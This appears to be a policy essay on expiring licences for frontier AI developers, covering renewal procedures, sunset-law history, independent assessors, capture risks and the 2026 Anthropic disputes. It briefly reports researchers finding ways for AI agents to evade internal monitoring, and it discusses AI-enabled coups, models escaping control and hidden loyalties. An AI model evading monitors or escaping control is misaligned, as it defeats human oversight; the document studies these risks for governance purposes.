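American administrative law offers another route for federal licences in general. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal properly and on time, the licence doesn't expire until the agency has made a final decision. This is a good rule, since a company that has done everything asked of it shouldn't have to close because an official is slow.

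Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, shows how long reactors can run past their licences' expiry dates while a renewal application is pending. Its owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to renew the licences of two reactors, and opponents including New York State fought the application. Unit 2's licence reached its expiry date in September 2013 and Unit 3's in December 2015, but both reactors kept running lawfully. The NRC renewed the licences in September 2018, almost five years after Unit 2's expiry date. By then Entergy had agreed with the state to close the plant, and the reactors shut down in 2020 and 2021.

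Five extra years made only a modest difference to a reactor, because its design and output hardly changed in that time. The same delay would turn a frontier developer's two-year licence into a seven-year one. Approving the renewal might attract attention, so a regulator that favoured the company could instead keep the old licence in force by repeatedly asking for more documents.

The rule could also cause a problem if the regulator's own power expired. Suppose Calder applies on time, and Congress then lets the licensing statute lapse before the regulator has decided. Calder could argue that its licence continues until a final decision, which no official now has the power to make. A court might well reject this argument, but the AI statute should rule it out expressly, because Congress can override section 558(c) only that way. The statute should say that a pending application extends a licence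 by 45 days at most, and never beyond the date when the regulator's power to grant licences ends.

### What should happen on the day?

A short automatic extension is the gentlest remedy when lawmakers mean to renew but miss the date, but it seems justified only if the legislature physically can't meet, for example after an attack, and then only once. Forty-five days would have covered the 2025 shutdown, which kept the information-sharing law out of force for 43 days, but at METR's rate AI time horizons would grow by about a third in that time. An extension that starts without a vote also rewards inaction, and everyone would soon treat it as part of the term. Lawmakers would also repeat it if they could. The information-sharing law has gone from one short extension to the next, which DWT says makes it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on it.

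A freeze on new training keeps the right default, and because existing services continue, it is mild enough to apply even if lawmakers miss the date by accident. The limits on using unreleased models inside the company should start on the same day, because insiders may have hoped for the missed date or helped to cause it, and the limits don't affect customers. The freeze is harsher when the whole licensing statute lapses, because it stops every developer at once and helps foreign rivals. But that also gives five companies and their investors a strong reason to get lawmakers to vote.

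The third remedy is to make sure a vote takes place. Congress already has special procedures for some measures, such as trade agreements, and could write one for renewals. A bill to renew the regulator's power would reach both Houses automatically six months before the expiry date. If a committee hadn't finished its work on the bill after two months, the bill would go to the full House or Senate anyway. Debate would have a time limit, which would prevent a filibuster in the Senate, and the final vote would come at least 90 days before expiry. That would give the regulator time to decide on each company's licence, and a company facing refusal time to wind down its training in an orderly way.

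A guaranteed vote would probably have saved the chemical-plant programme, which had overwhelming support in the House but never got a vote in the Senate before it expired. It might also have helped the information-sharing law. It would have done little for Section 702, because members did vote in June and the extensions failed. That is as it should be, because the guarantee is meant to stop laws from lapsing through neglect while leaving lawmakers free to refuse renewal.

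Fast procedures usually ban amendments, which is a drawback because the East India Company's history suggests that a legislature gets most of its influence from changing the terms. The procedure could allow only amendments that concern the licence criteria, so that nobody could hold up the vote over an unrelated appointment or housing standard. Someone would have to decide which amendments qualify, and those decisions would be disputed.

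The guarantee of a vote is also limited, because each House controls its own rules and can set the procedure aside by majority vote at any time. Even if both Houses passed a renewal in time, the president could still veto it.

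## How can renewal be kept from becoming a formality?

Legislators can hold a required renewal vote without giving it much thought. In March 2018, a Commons committee used only 14 of its allotted 90 minutes to consider whether the Armed Forces Act 2006 should stay in force for another year. If Congress renewed the power to license frontier developers with as little thought, the expiry date wouldn't restrain anyone.

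A renewal is a formality if lawmakers learn nothing from it, have no real chance of refusing, and leave the terms unchanged. All three can be checked afterwards. Lawmakers learned something if they received facts before the vote because of the deadline, preferably from someone other than the body seeking renewal. Narrow votes and withdrawn applications suggest that refusal was possible. Changes in the terms are visible in the text, though a fair count includes powers that a government gave up beforehand to win the vote. The length of a debate is weaker evidence, because members may spend it on other subjects.

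### Renewals in the British Parliament

The yearly orders for the armed forces do badly on every count. The 2018 meeting took 14 minutes. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2018* (2018) records that the opposition spokesman was tempted to make a long speech but thought it would be unwelcome at 8:55 on a Tuesday morning. The 2020 meeting took 23 minutes. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2020* (2020) records that the minister found it odd "that we just sit here and read out a bit of paper". Chris Bryant, a Labour MP, doubted whether the meeting counted as the Commons granting consent, since most members had no idea it was happening.

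In 2025 the government moved the debate to the main chamber, where it lasted about an hour. Mark Francois, for the opposition, conceded that the order might look like "a mere formality" and promised not to oppose it. He then asked about the next Armed Forces Bill, the prosecution of Northern Ireland veterans, and the legal position of any troops sent to Ukraine (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Other members asked about cadets, the Royal Marines and icebreakers. Members learned something about defence, but very little about how commanders and courts martial were using the powers being renewed. Nobody forced a vote on any of these orders, or on the 2024 order, when the Conservative spokesman called his party's support "total" (Hansard's *Draft Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2024* (2024)).

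The Ministry of Defence tried to drop the yearly orders in its 2005 Bill but restored them after two Commons committees resisted. The committees may have been right, because a vote that is usually a formality takes little effort, and Parliament can use it in a year when something has gone badly wrong. The Lords spent five hours on the 2017 order.

The five-yearly Acts do much better. A Commons motion of January 2026 gave a select committee until 30 April to examine the latest Bill before the whole House went through it. Members can also change what the Act says, though this can take years. Lord Craig, a former head of the armed forces, told the Lords in 2025 that he had tabled an amendment to the 2011 Bill on the armed forces covenant, the nation's promise of fair treatment for those who serve. In 2021 he and others pressed for central government to have a legal duty to consider the covenant,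 but won only a promise of further study (Parallel Parliament). The 2026 Bill is meant to put the covenant fully into law, according to the UK government's *Armed Forces Bill 26 Memo*. But the government can also use a renewal to make changes it wants. The same Bill would remove a duty to report to Parliament on reserve forces, according to the UK government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026*.

**Terrorism powers.** After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, Parliament let ministers exclude suspects from Great Britain or Northern Ireland and gave the police wide powers of detention. Parliament had to renew the powers every six months, and from 1976 every year. The Commons renewed them by 136 votes to 33 in 1979 (Hansard (1979)), not an unusually one-sided vote. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Searchlight or Veil* (2014) notes that these debates never led to repeal, but that the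 need for yearly renewal first prompted independent review of the powers. Britain still has an independent reviewer, decades after the original Act ended. In 1998 ministers left the exclusion powers out of the renewal, so those lapsed while the rest continued.

Parliament came closer to refusing renewal of control orders, which restricted the lives of terrorism suspects whom the government could not put on trial. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reports that only 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate, in 2006, and that members in debates like this spent much of their 90 minutes complaining that the time was too short. In 2009 the Lords voted 135 to 48 against a motion to refuse renewal (UK Parliament's *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* (2009)). A year later the vote was 57 to 49 (UK Parliament's *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* (2010)). Both Houses had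 to agree to renewal, so the powers would have ended if five peers had changed sides. The same day, peers voted 50 to 43 to record their regret that ministers had not found a more just and effective alternative.

A new government took office two months later and replaced control orders in 2011. Court rulings and the change of government probably did more to end control orders than the yearly votes, though the votes did show that support was falling. The replacement powers had a five-year sunset clause, and in 2016 the Commons extended them without debate (PSA Parliaments).

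Parliament debated the Coronavirus Act for just over 13 hours in March 2020, compared with more than 58 for the emergency anti-terrorism law of 2001, according to CVRO (2021), a University of Birmingham project on the pandemic. To compensate for the haste, ministers promised the Commons a vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue. In September 2020, members renewed the powers by 330 to 24 after a 90-minute debate. More than 300 members took no part in that vote (The Herald). The Commons renewed the powers again in March 2021, by 484 to 76.

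*Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* (Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras, 2021) examines the March debate. That debate was longer, at 210 minutes, but it covered five motions, or 42 minutes each if members shared the time evenly. Three days beforehand, the government published a 68-page report in which it promised to end two sets of regulations that let the police keep some people's fingerprints and DNA for longer. One MP welcomed this in the debate. Ministers corrected the report after the vote, during a recess, and one of the two sets stayed in force.

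Members also had to keep all the temporary powers or none. *Coronavirus Act renewal* (Fowler, 2021) explains that the Speaker refused to allow amendments because any doubt about what the House had decided might end up in court. If the House had voted against renewal, ministers would have had up to 21 days to end the powers. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, drafted a replacement law that Parliament could have passed in that time, but the Commons never debated it.

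Even so, by October 2021 ministers had ended 13 provisions and offered to end seven more, plus part of an eighth. Before the March vote, they had already dropped some of the most disputed powers, over social care and the detention of mental health patients. Fowler thinks ministers gave up powers partly to reassure MPs about the rest. The deadline therefore seems to have had some effect, though ministers chose which powers to give up.

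### Texas and the sunset laws of other states

Texas probably has the best-known system for ensuring that renewal involves a real review. Most state agencies expire every 12 years unless the legislature passes a bill to keep them. Before that, each agency must write a self-evaluation. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, a body of ten legislators and two members of the public, then spend months investigating the agency and publish recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on what to propose to the legislature.

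The commission has carried out more than 500 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished more than 90 agencies as a result, but it moved or merged the work of more than half of them. About four in five reviews leave the agency in place, usually with a changed statute. Legislators have adopted most of the commission's recommendations. Texas does well on information and terms, and passably on refusal, though the agencies it abolishes are mostly small boards that few people would miss.

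The deadline also gives politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas senate held up a bill to keep several agencies alive, including the board that licenses doctors, to gain leverage for bills on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. Politicians would be at least as tempted to hold up an AI renewal bill, since the country's most valuable companies would be waiting on it.

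About three dozen states passed sunset laws between 1976 and the early 1980s. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that around a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of work, lobbyists crowded the hearings, and few agencies closed. Officials often said, though, that agencies ran better afterwards. Colorado, which started the movement, spent far more on its first reviews than it saved by abolishing a few minor boards.

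States have also used these reviews to ask whether an occupation needs a licence at all. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Reviewers sometimes recommended doing so, but legislators listened to members of the occupation, who cared much more about the result than anyone else did. Frontier developers would have the same advantage over the public, and much more money than these occupations had.

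### The case for temporary laws

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the standard article on the subject, mainly argues that lawmakers know least about a new risk when they first respond to it, and that a law that expires lets them decide again when they know more. Expiry also gives officials who need the law a reason to explain how they are using it. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, though he accepts that passing a law repeatedly takes time and gives interest groups more occasions to bargain. Rebecca Kysar's study of expiring tax breaks, *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), is more hostile to expiry dates because they help politicians raise money from the companies that want each extension.

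In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás applies the case for temporary laws to new technology. She argues that an end date is useful if lawmakers plan in advance what they want to find out and evaluate the law before it ends. Antonios Kouroutakis, in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), puts more weight on control, because a legislature keeps a hold on a power that it delegates for a short time. He also notes that end dates help contested laws to pass. Using an end date to help a law pass can conflict with using it to keep control. Members of Parliament accepted 13 hours of debate on the Coronavirus Act partly because they expected proper reviews later. If renewals turn out to be a formality, an end date that wins over doubters at the start can leave a law with less scrutiny overall.

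For AI, this is a reason to write the questions into the licensing statute. If lawmakers want to know in two years whether anyone at a developer has private use of a stronger model than its customers have, someone has to start keeping records of that use now.

### The two-year limit on money for the army

In *Federalist 26* (1787), one of a series of essays urging the states to ratify the US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton defended its two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to decide each time whether to keep an army, he wrote, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". He expected party rivalry to keep the debate going, because the opposition would always be eager to attack the majority over the army. He also expected the state legislatures to be quick to raise the alarm.

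Hamilton also argued that an army large enough to threaten liberty could grow only by stages, so plotters would have to win one vote after another. This safeguard works less well for AI, because a developer could win one vote with a fairly harmless model and have a dangerous model long before the next vote.

Since 1904, government lawyers have read the two-year limit narrowly, as covering the upkeep of soldiers but not the purchase of weapons, which Congress can fund for longer. Congress still votes most of the money every year and has also passed a yearly defence authorisation bill since 1961, but it has never come close to refusing to have an army.

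Congress does change the terms, though. In 1973 it used spending bills to end American combat in Indochina from 15 August. The defence bill for 2022 took decisions about prosecuting murder, rape and several other serious crimes away from commanders and gave them to independent military lawyers. This changed military discipline, which Britain's yearly orders hardly touch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had campaigned for a similar change since 2013, and the yearly bill let her try again after repeated defeats. Congress also overrode President Trump's veto of the bill for 2021.

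The yearly bills are influential partly because they are enormous. Members attach hundreds of provisions, many of which have little to do with defence, to a bill that nearly everyone wants to pass.

| Renewal | New information? | Real chance of refusal? | Changed terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly UK armed forces orders | Little about the powers themselves | No | No |
| Five-yearly Armed Forces Acts | Yes, through a select committee | No | Yes |
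| Prevention of Terrorism Acts | Yes, from independent reviewers | Hardly any | Occasionally |
| Control orders | Some | By 2010, in the Lords | Only when the government replaced them |
| Coronavirus Act | Some, but late and partly wrong | No | Yes, as ministers chose |
| Texas agencies | Yes | For small agencies | Usually |
| Yearly US defence bills | Yes | No | Yes |

The scores are judgements, but those for refusal are so poor that small errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Legislatures rarely refuse to renew anything the country relies on. They get information and new terms much more often, when somebody has investigated beforehand and members can amend the text.

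### Who would give lawmakers the evidence?

The Texas reviews and the terrorism reviewers are good evidence that an independent report before the vote helps keep renewal from becoming a formality. This safeguard fails when the report comes late, or when the people who want the renewal write it, as ministers did for the Coronavirus Act. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a system of federal regulation that would expire after nine years, and would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, review each part before then. The plan is right to put the review before the expiry, but nine years is far too long, and expiry would free developers from the rules when it should end their licences.

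If a renewal bill reaches Congress six months before the licensing power expires, the report should come out the same day. The last date for a vote would be three months later, and models' time horizons would nearly double in that time, so the authors should also publish a short update just before that date.

**Assessors inside the companies.** Outside reviewers have to know what to ask for, which is hard when the models are secret. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,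 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In an earlier exercise with this kind of access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Nobody could have discovered this by testing a released product. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

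The arrangements have two weaknesses as a source of evidence for a renewal vote. The first is that the developer has to agree to the scope, and a chief executive with a secret project is unlikely to let assessors investigate it. The second is that findings can be delayed, which is more dangerous than redacting them. If the vote is due by 1 April and an assessor finishes in February, a 90-day delay would keep the findings from lawmakers until after the vote. A licensing law could make access a condition of the licence, ban delays that run past the vote, and give a legislative committee the full text in confidence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests something similar for developers' safety reports, with an unredacted copy for the regulator and someone to settle disputes about what to withhold.

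Proposals differ on who the assessors should be. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants outsiders with government backing to read a company's logs, sit in its cafeteria and ask to see its executives. He thinks officials would be too intrusive in that role, and that AI researchers would stop talking when an official came in. ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private ones later, if enough good ones exist. Developers would pay the private examiners through a fund run by the regulator, so that no examiner depended directly on a client.

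ARI and Leicht both see a danger that examiners will grow too friendly with the company. ARI would rotate them and restrict their moves into jobs with developers they had examined. Leicht accepts that rotation would leave blind spots. Examiners may also see a danger and still not stop it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The examiners' findings should therefore go directly to lawmakers, along with a list of what the company has not fixed.

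**Congress needs technical staff who can read these reports.** The Institute for Security and Technology warns that lawmakers without their own capacity would merely ratify what companies propose. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced hundreds of studies on about $20 million a year, until a new majority stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO has since built up a science and technology team, but AI companies pay far more than Congress does. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which licence fees could easily cover. Protecting them from a majority that dislikes their conclusions is harder. No statute can fully do so, because the next Congress can repeal it.

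### Arranging the decision

One way to keep renewal from becoming a formality is to put the burden of proof on the applicant. Texas requires an agency under review to account for itself before anyone else speaks. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, published in June 2026, would do nearly the opposite. Government evaluators would test the most capable models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that if the evaluators missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

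A developer applying for renewal can't prove that none of its models has a hidden loyalty, so a law that required such proof would either block every renewal or be reduced to having developers sign a form. A developer can prove narrower things, such as who is able to change a model's instructions, where every copy of the weights is, and what its chips have been used for. Suppose Calder, the invented developer with 60,000 chips, can't account for 3 per cent of their time over a two-year licence. That is enough for about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, four times the level at which ControlAI would require a licence. The gap is itself a reason to refuse renewal, or at least to set stricter terms, and the regulator should not have to show that Calder misused the missing time.

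This device fails if the regulator accepts the paperwork without checking it, and large companies are good at paperwork.

**A stand-alone vote.** Lock and colleagues' complaint about the crowded March debate led to a recommendation, repeated in Political Quarterly, that the Commons should consider the renewal on its own. But the yearly army orders have always been considered on their own, and hardly anyone attends, and MPs pass them without any record of who agreed. A separate vote also deprives members of the influence they get from attaching demands to a larger bill. It seems worth having only if members can amend the terms and if the clerks record every name, as Hamilton's remark about constituents implies.

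Texas keeps its reviews of agencies manageable by taking a batch in each legislative session. A regulator could similarly stagger the end dates of AI licences. With five frontier developers and two-year licences, it could decide a case roughly every five months. However, if a licence was due to end after the licensing power itself expired, the company would either get a shorter term than its rivals or keep training without the legislature's consent.

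A simpler answer is to stagger the investigations and keep one end date, much as ARI would spread its reviews over the later years of the programme. The regulator could examine one developer at a time, and lawmakers would still have all five reports before the vote. But the oldest report would be well over a year old by then and would need a fresh check.

### Dependence and partial renewal

These devices give lawmakers better reasons to refuse, but refusing gets harder with each renewal. Customers build a developer's models into their work during every licence term. Hospitals stop training people to do what the models do, and government departments cancel their previous contracts. The developer can also hire former regulators and place data centres in the districts of influential members. By the fifth renewal, lawmakers may find it nearly impossible to refuse a company they could easily have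 refused at the first, even if its conduct has become worse.

To see how fast this could happen, suppose the loss from a full cut-off starts at 100, in the units used earlier, and grows by half each term, while the loss from a coup stays at 1,000. If a cut-off would prevent the coup, lawmakers should refuse renewal only when they think the probability of a coup is higher than the figure in the last column.

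| Renewal | Cost of ending everything | Chance of a coup that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10% |
| Second | 150 | 15% |
| Third | 225 | 23% |
| Fourth | 338 | 34% |
| Fifth | 506 | 51% |

With two-year terms, the fifth renewal would come eight years after the first. By then, lawmakers would have to think a coup more likely than not before they would refuse to renew a licence, and evidence that strong would probably arrive too late to act on.

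The loss from stopping only new training, which was 5 units, would grow more slowly because no hospital depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. Investors will have more at stake after eight years, but even if the loss doubled to 10 units, a 1 per cent chance of a coup would justify the halt, provided the halt would prevent the coup. Partial renewal, which continues some rights and ends others, is therefore the main answer to growing dependence.

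The Speaker's rulings on the Coronavirus Act show why the licensing statute has to provide for partial renewal in advance. It could list each right separately, including internal deployment, new training and release, with any right left out of the renewal bill ending on the expiry date. This would make the legislature's decision clear. Lawmakers renewing the statute would decide which rights any developer could hold, and the regulator would decide which of those each company gets.

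Partial renewal can also become a formality. Ministers who wanted to keep their main pandemic powers could offer to give up ones they no longer used, and a frontier developer might offer to give up a product it was about to withdraw. This would be harder if members voted first on the developer's internal use of unreleased models. Members might also always choose partial renewal once it is available, even when a developer's conduct calls for closing the company down.

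### A prepared successor

A caretaker like the one that ran WLBT, the Mississippi television station, would make a full refusal less disruptive, especially if the legislature arranged it in advance. American bank regulators routinely make such arrangements. They closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and a temporary bank under their control opened for its customers the following Monday. Large banks also have to file plans for their own orderly failure. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the biggest, including JPMorgan Chase, as not credible, so someone has to test these plans as well as collect them.

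Running a released model is in some ways easier than running a bank. Cloud companies already serve several developers' models from their own data centres, so a cloud company acting as caretaker would have the machines and much of the expertise. It would be allowed to run those models with their safeguards and fix security flaws, but not to train new ones. Once a year, the caretaker would take over some real customers for a day to test whether the plan worked.

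The obvious caretakers are the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three own stakes in frontier developers, and Google is one itself. They might lobby for a rival to lose its licence, or refuse to give the service back. A fixed fee, a ban on keeping the developer's customers and an end date for the caretaker's own permission would reduce the temptation, but each refusal to renew a licence would still leave more of the world's AI running on these companies' machines.

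## Could expiring licences concentrate power instead of limiting it?

An expiring licence shifts power from a developer's insiders to whoever decides on renewal, and those people may want the technology for themselves. Officials could make obedience a condition of renewal. Large developers could shape the rules to keep rivals out, or win over the legislators who vote. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI projects, among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A scheme that shifts power from one of these groups to another might not make a coup less likely.

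### Renewal as a demand for obedience

Suppose a president wants AI systems that carry out presidential orders without checking whether the orders are lawful. Seizing a developer would attract attention. But if the developer's licence is about to expire, an official only has to mention the date and say what the government wants. The managers may agree without receiving an order that a court could review.

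The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 makes this easy to believe. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and much other military work, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance.

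On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either dangerous or indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still negotiating, and emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

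Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, which Anthropic had challenged in Washington. The court weighed the military's need for AI during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, MeriTalk reports.

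The export-control order of 12 June came from the Commerce Department. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the Treasury secretary. Commerce then told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It adds that the technique at issue had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

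Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

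Neither provision settles whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But Claude's users receive answers, not weights or source code, and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a rival model. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, apparently before any judge had ruled.

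### Was it retaliation?

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included a complaint about criticism, but Michael also wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in one such operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the armed forces cannot be sure what they can rely on if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

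Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. By then the Pentagon had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models already delivered. Its only remaining justification was "trust", and Lin thought officials distrusted the company mainly because it had criticised them in public.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other, broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic trains limits into each new version of Claude. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

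One designation is therefore void and the other stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

No court is known to have decided whether the June order was also retaliation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the order's secrecy and the earlier dispute led people to suspect it was. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statement that, two weeks after the order, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials were evidently worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased them, which makes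 its cooperation hard to interpret.

### Would fixed dates, criteria and courts have helped?

Hegseth had a point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" having a veto over military operations. But England's Bill of Rights was a response to a king who had kept an army without Parliament's consent, so the army's history doesn't support leaving such decisions to the executive alone. On the same principle, Congress should decide whether the armed forces may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

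A licence with a fixed expiry date, which officials could revoke early only for a stated breach, would have made it harder for them to surprise a company. Hegseth's ultimatum ran for three days, and the June letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. But officials would also know exactly when a company would be weakest, and refusing to renew its licence would do more damage than the Pentagon's measures. Those measures threatened several billion dollars of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, while losing the right to train would threaten every model it hoped to build.

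**Published criteria** restrain officials only if they are narrow. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive acts, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". The majority stretched it to cover restrictions that Anthropic had openly written into its contracts. If a licensing law allowed refusal for "national security", that term could be stretched in the same way. The law should also list forbidden grounds for refusal, such as declining a government contract or criticising officials. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label. If the licensing criteria were vague, every developer would face that choice at every renewal.

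**Court review.** Lin's first ruling came 27 days after Trump's announcement, which is quick for a court but longer than the entire 18-day shutdown in June. An expiring licence would also weaken the company's position. A company can go back to work when a judge suspends an unlawful order, but if its licence has expired, suspending an unlawful refusal to renew doesn't give it a new one. The statute could let a judge use the 45-day extension proposed earlier for pending applications. That would have been long enough for Lin's first ruling, but not for her final one in August.

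Under Rasser's proposed remedy, the restriction on a developer lapses by default, whereas under an expiring licence the permission does. A new agency could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review, but the order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and made a written finding within 30 days. The two defaults can be combined, so that an official who halts a developer during its licence has to keep justifying the halt, and the developer has to justify a renewal when the licence ends.

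All these protections fail if the government can get round the licensing law. In 2026 it used procurement law, export rules and social media posts. A licensing law would have to close these routes more completely than the original FRONTIER Act's emergency clause, which covered only one reason for restricting a model. The regulator should also be outside the Commerce Department, where all three leading bills would put it, because the Commerce Secretary signed the June letter. Without such protections, an expiring licence would have done more to help the government against Anthropic than to restrain the government.

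### Protection for established companies

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator depends on the companies for information, its staff may hope to work for them, and hardly anyone else follows the details.

Licences also raise the cost of entry. Calder's 150 security and monitoring staff would cost $90 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 30 per cent of the total funds of a newcomer that has raised $300 million. Expiry adds to the newcomer's disadvantage, because investors know that regulators usually renew established companies' licences, as the FCC did with broadcasters, but have no such reassurance about a newcomer. The leading developers could also lobby against a rival each time its licence came up for renewal.

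Rasser argues that capture is worse without a proper agency, because in June a private report from a competitor, Amazon, led to a worldwide shutdown with no independent check. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so rivalry doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The general point still holds, because a published procedure gives less of an advantage to a chief executive who can telephone a cabinet secretary.

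Size thresholds are the usual way to protect small companies. The original FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold would have exempted universities and most start-ups, but a company would reach it just as it became a serious competitor to the leaders. Lawmakers could ease the burden on newcomers by charging fees in proportion to revenue and using them to pay for newcomers' inspections. They could also give newcomers a year to meet the more expensive conditions, except those that protect their model weights.

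Developers that publish their weights can't list every copy of a released model or put every copy in custody, so licence criteria written with Anthropic or OpenAI in mind might exclude them altogether. American users might then turn to open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which an American licence would not cover.

Publishing a model ends its maker's private advantage, so a regulator could measure how far a company's internal models are ahead of those available to outsiders, and count a small gap in favour of renewal. The rule would need an exception for models too dangerous to publish, because otherwise it would give developers a reason to release them.

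### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

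Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking one. The draft would also override some state laws without giving Commerce the power to set safety standards, so only another Act of Congress could tighten the rules.

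Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

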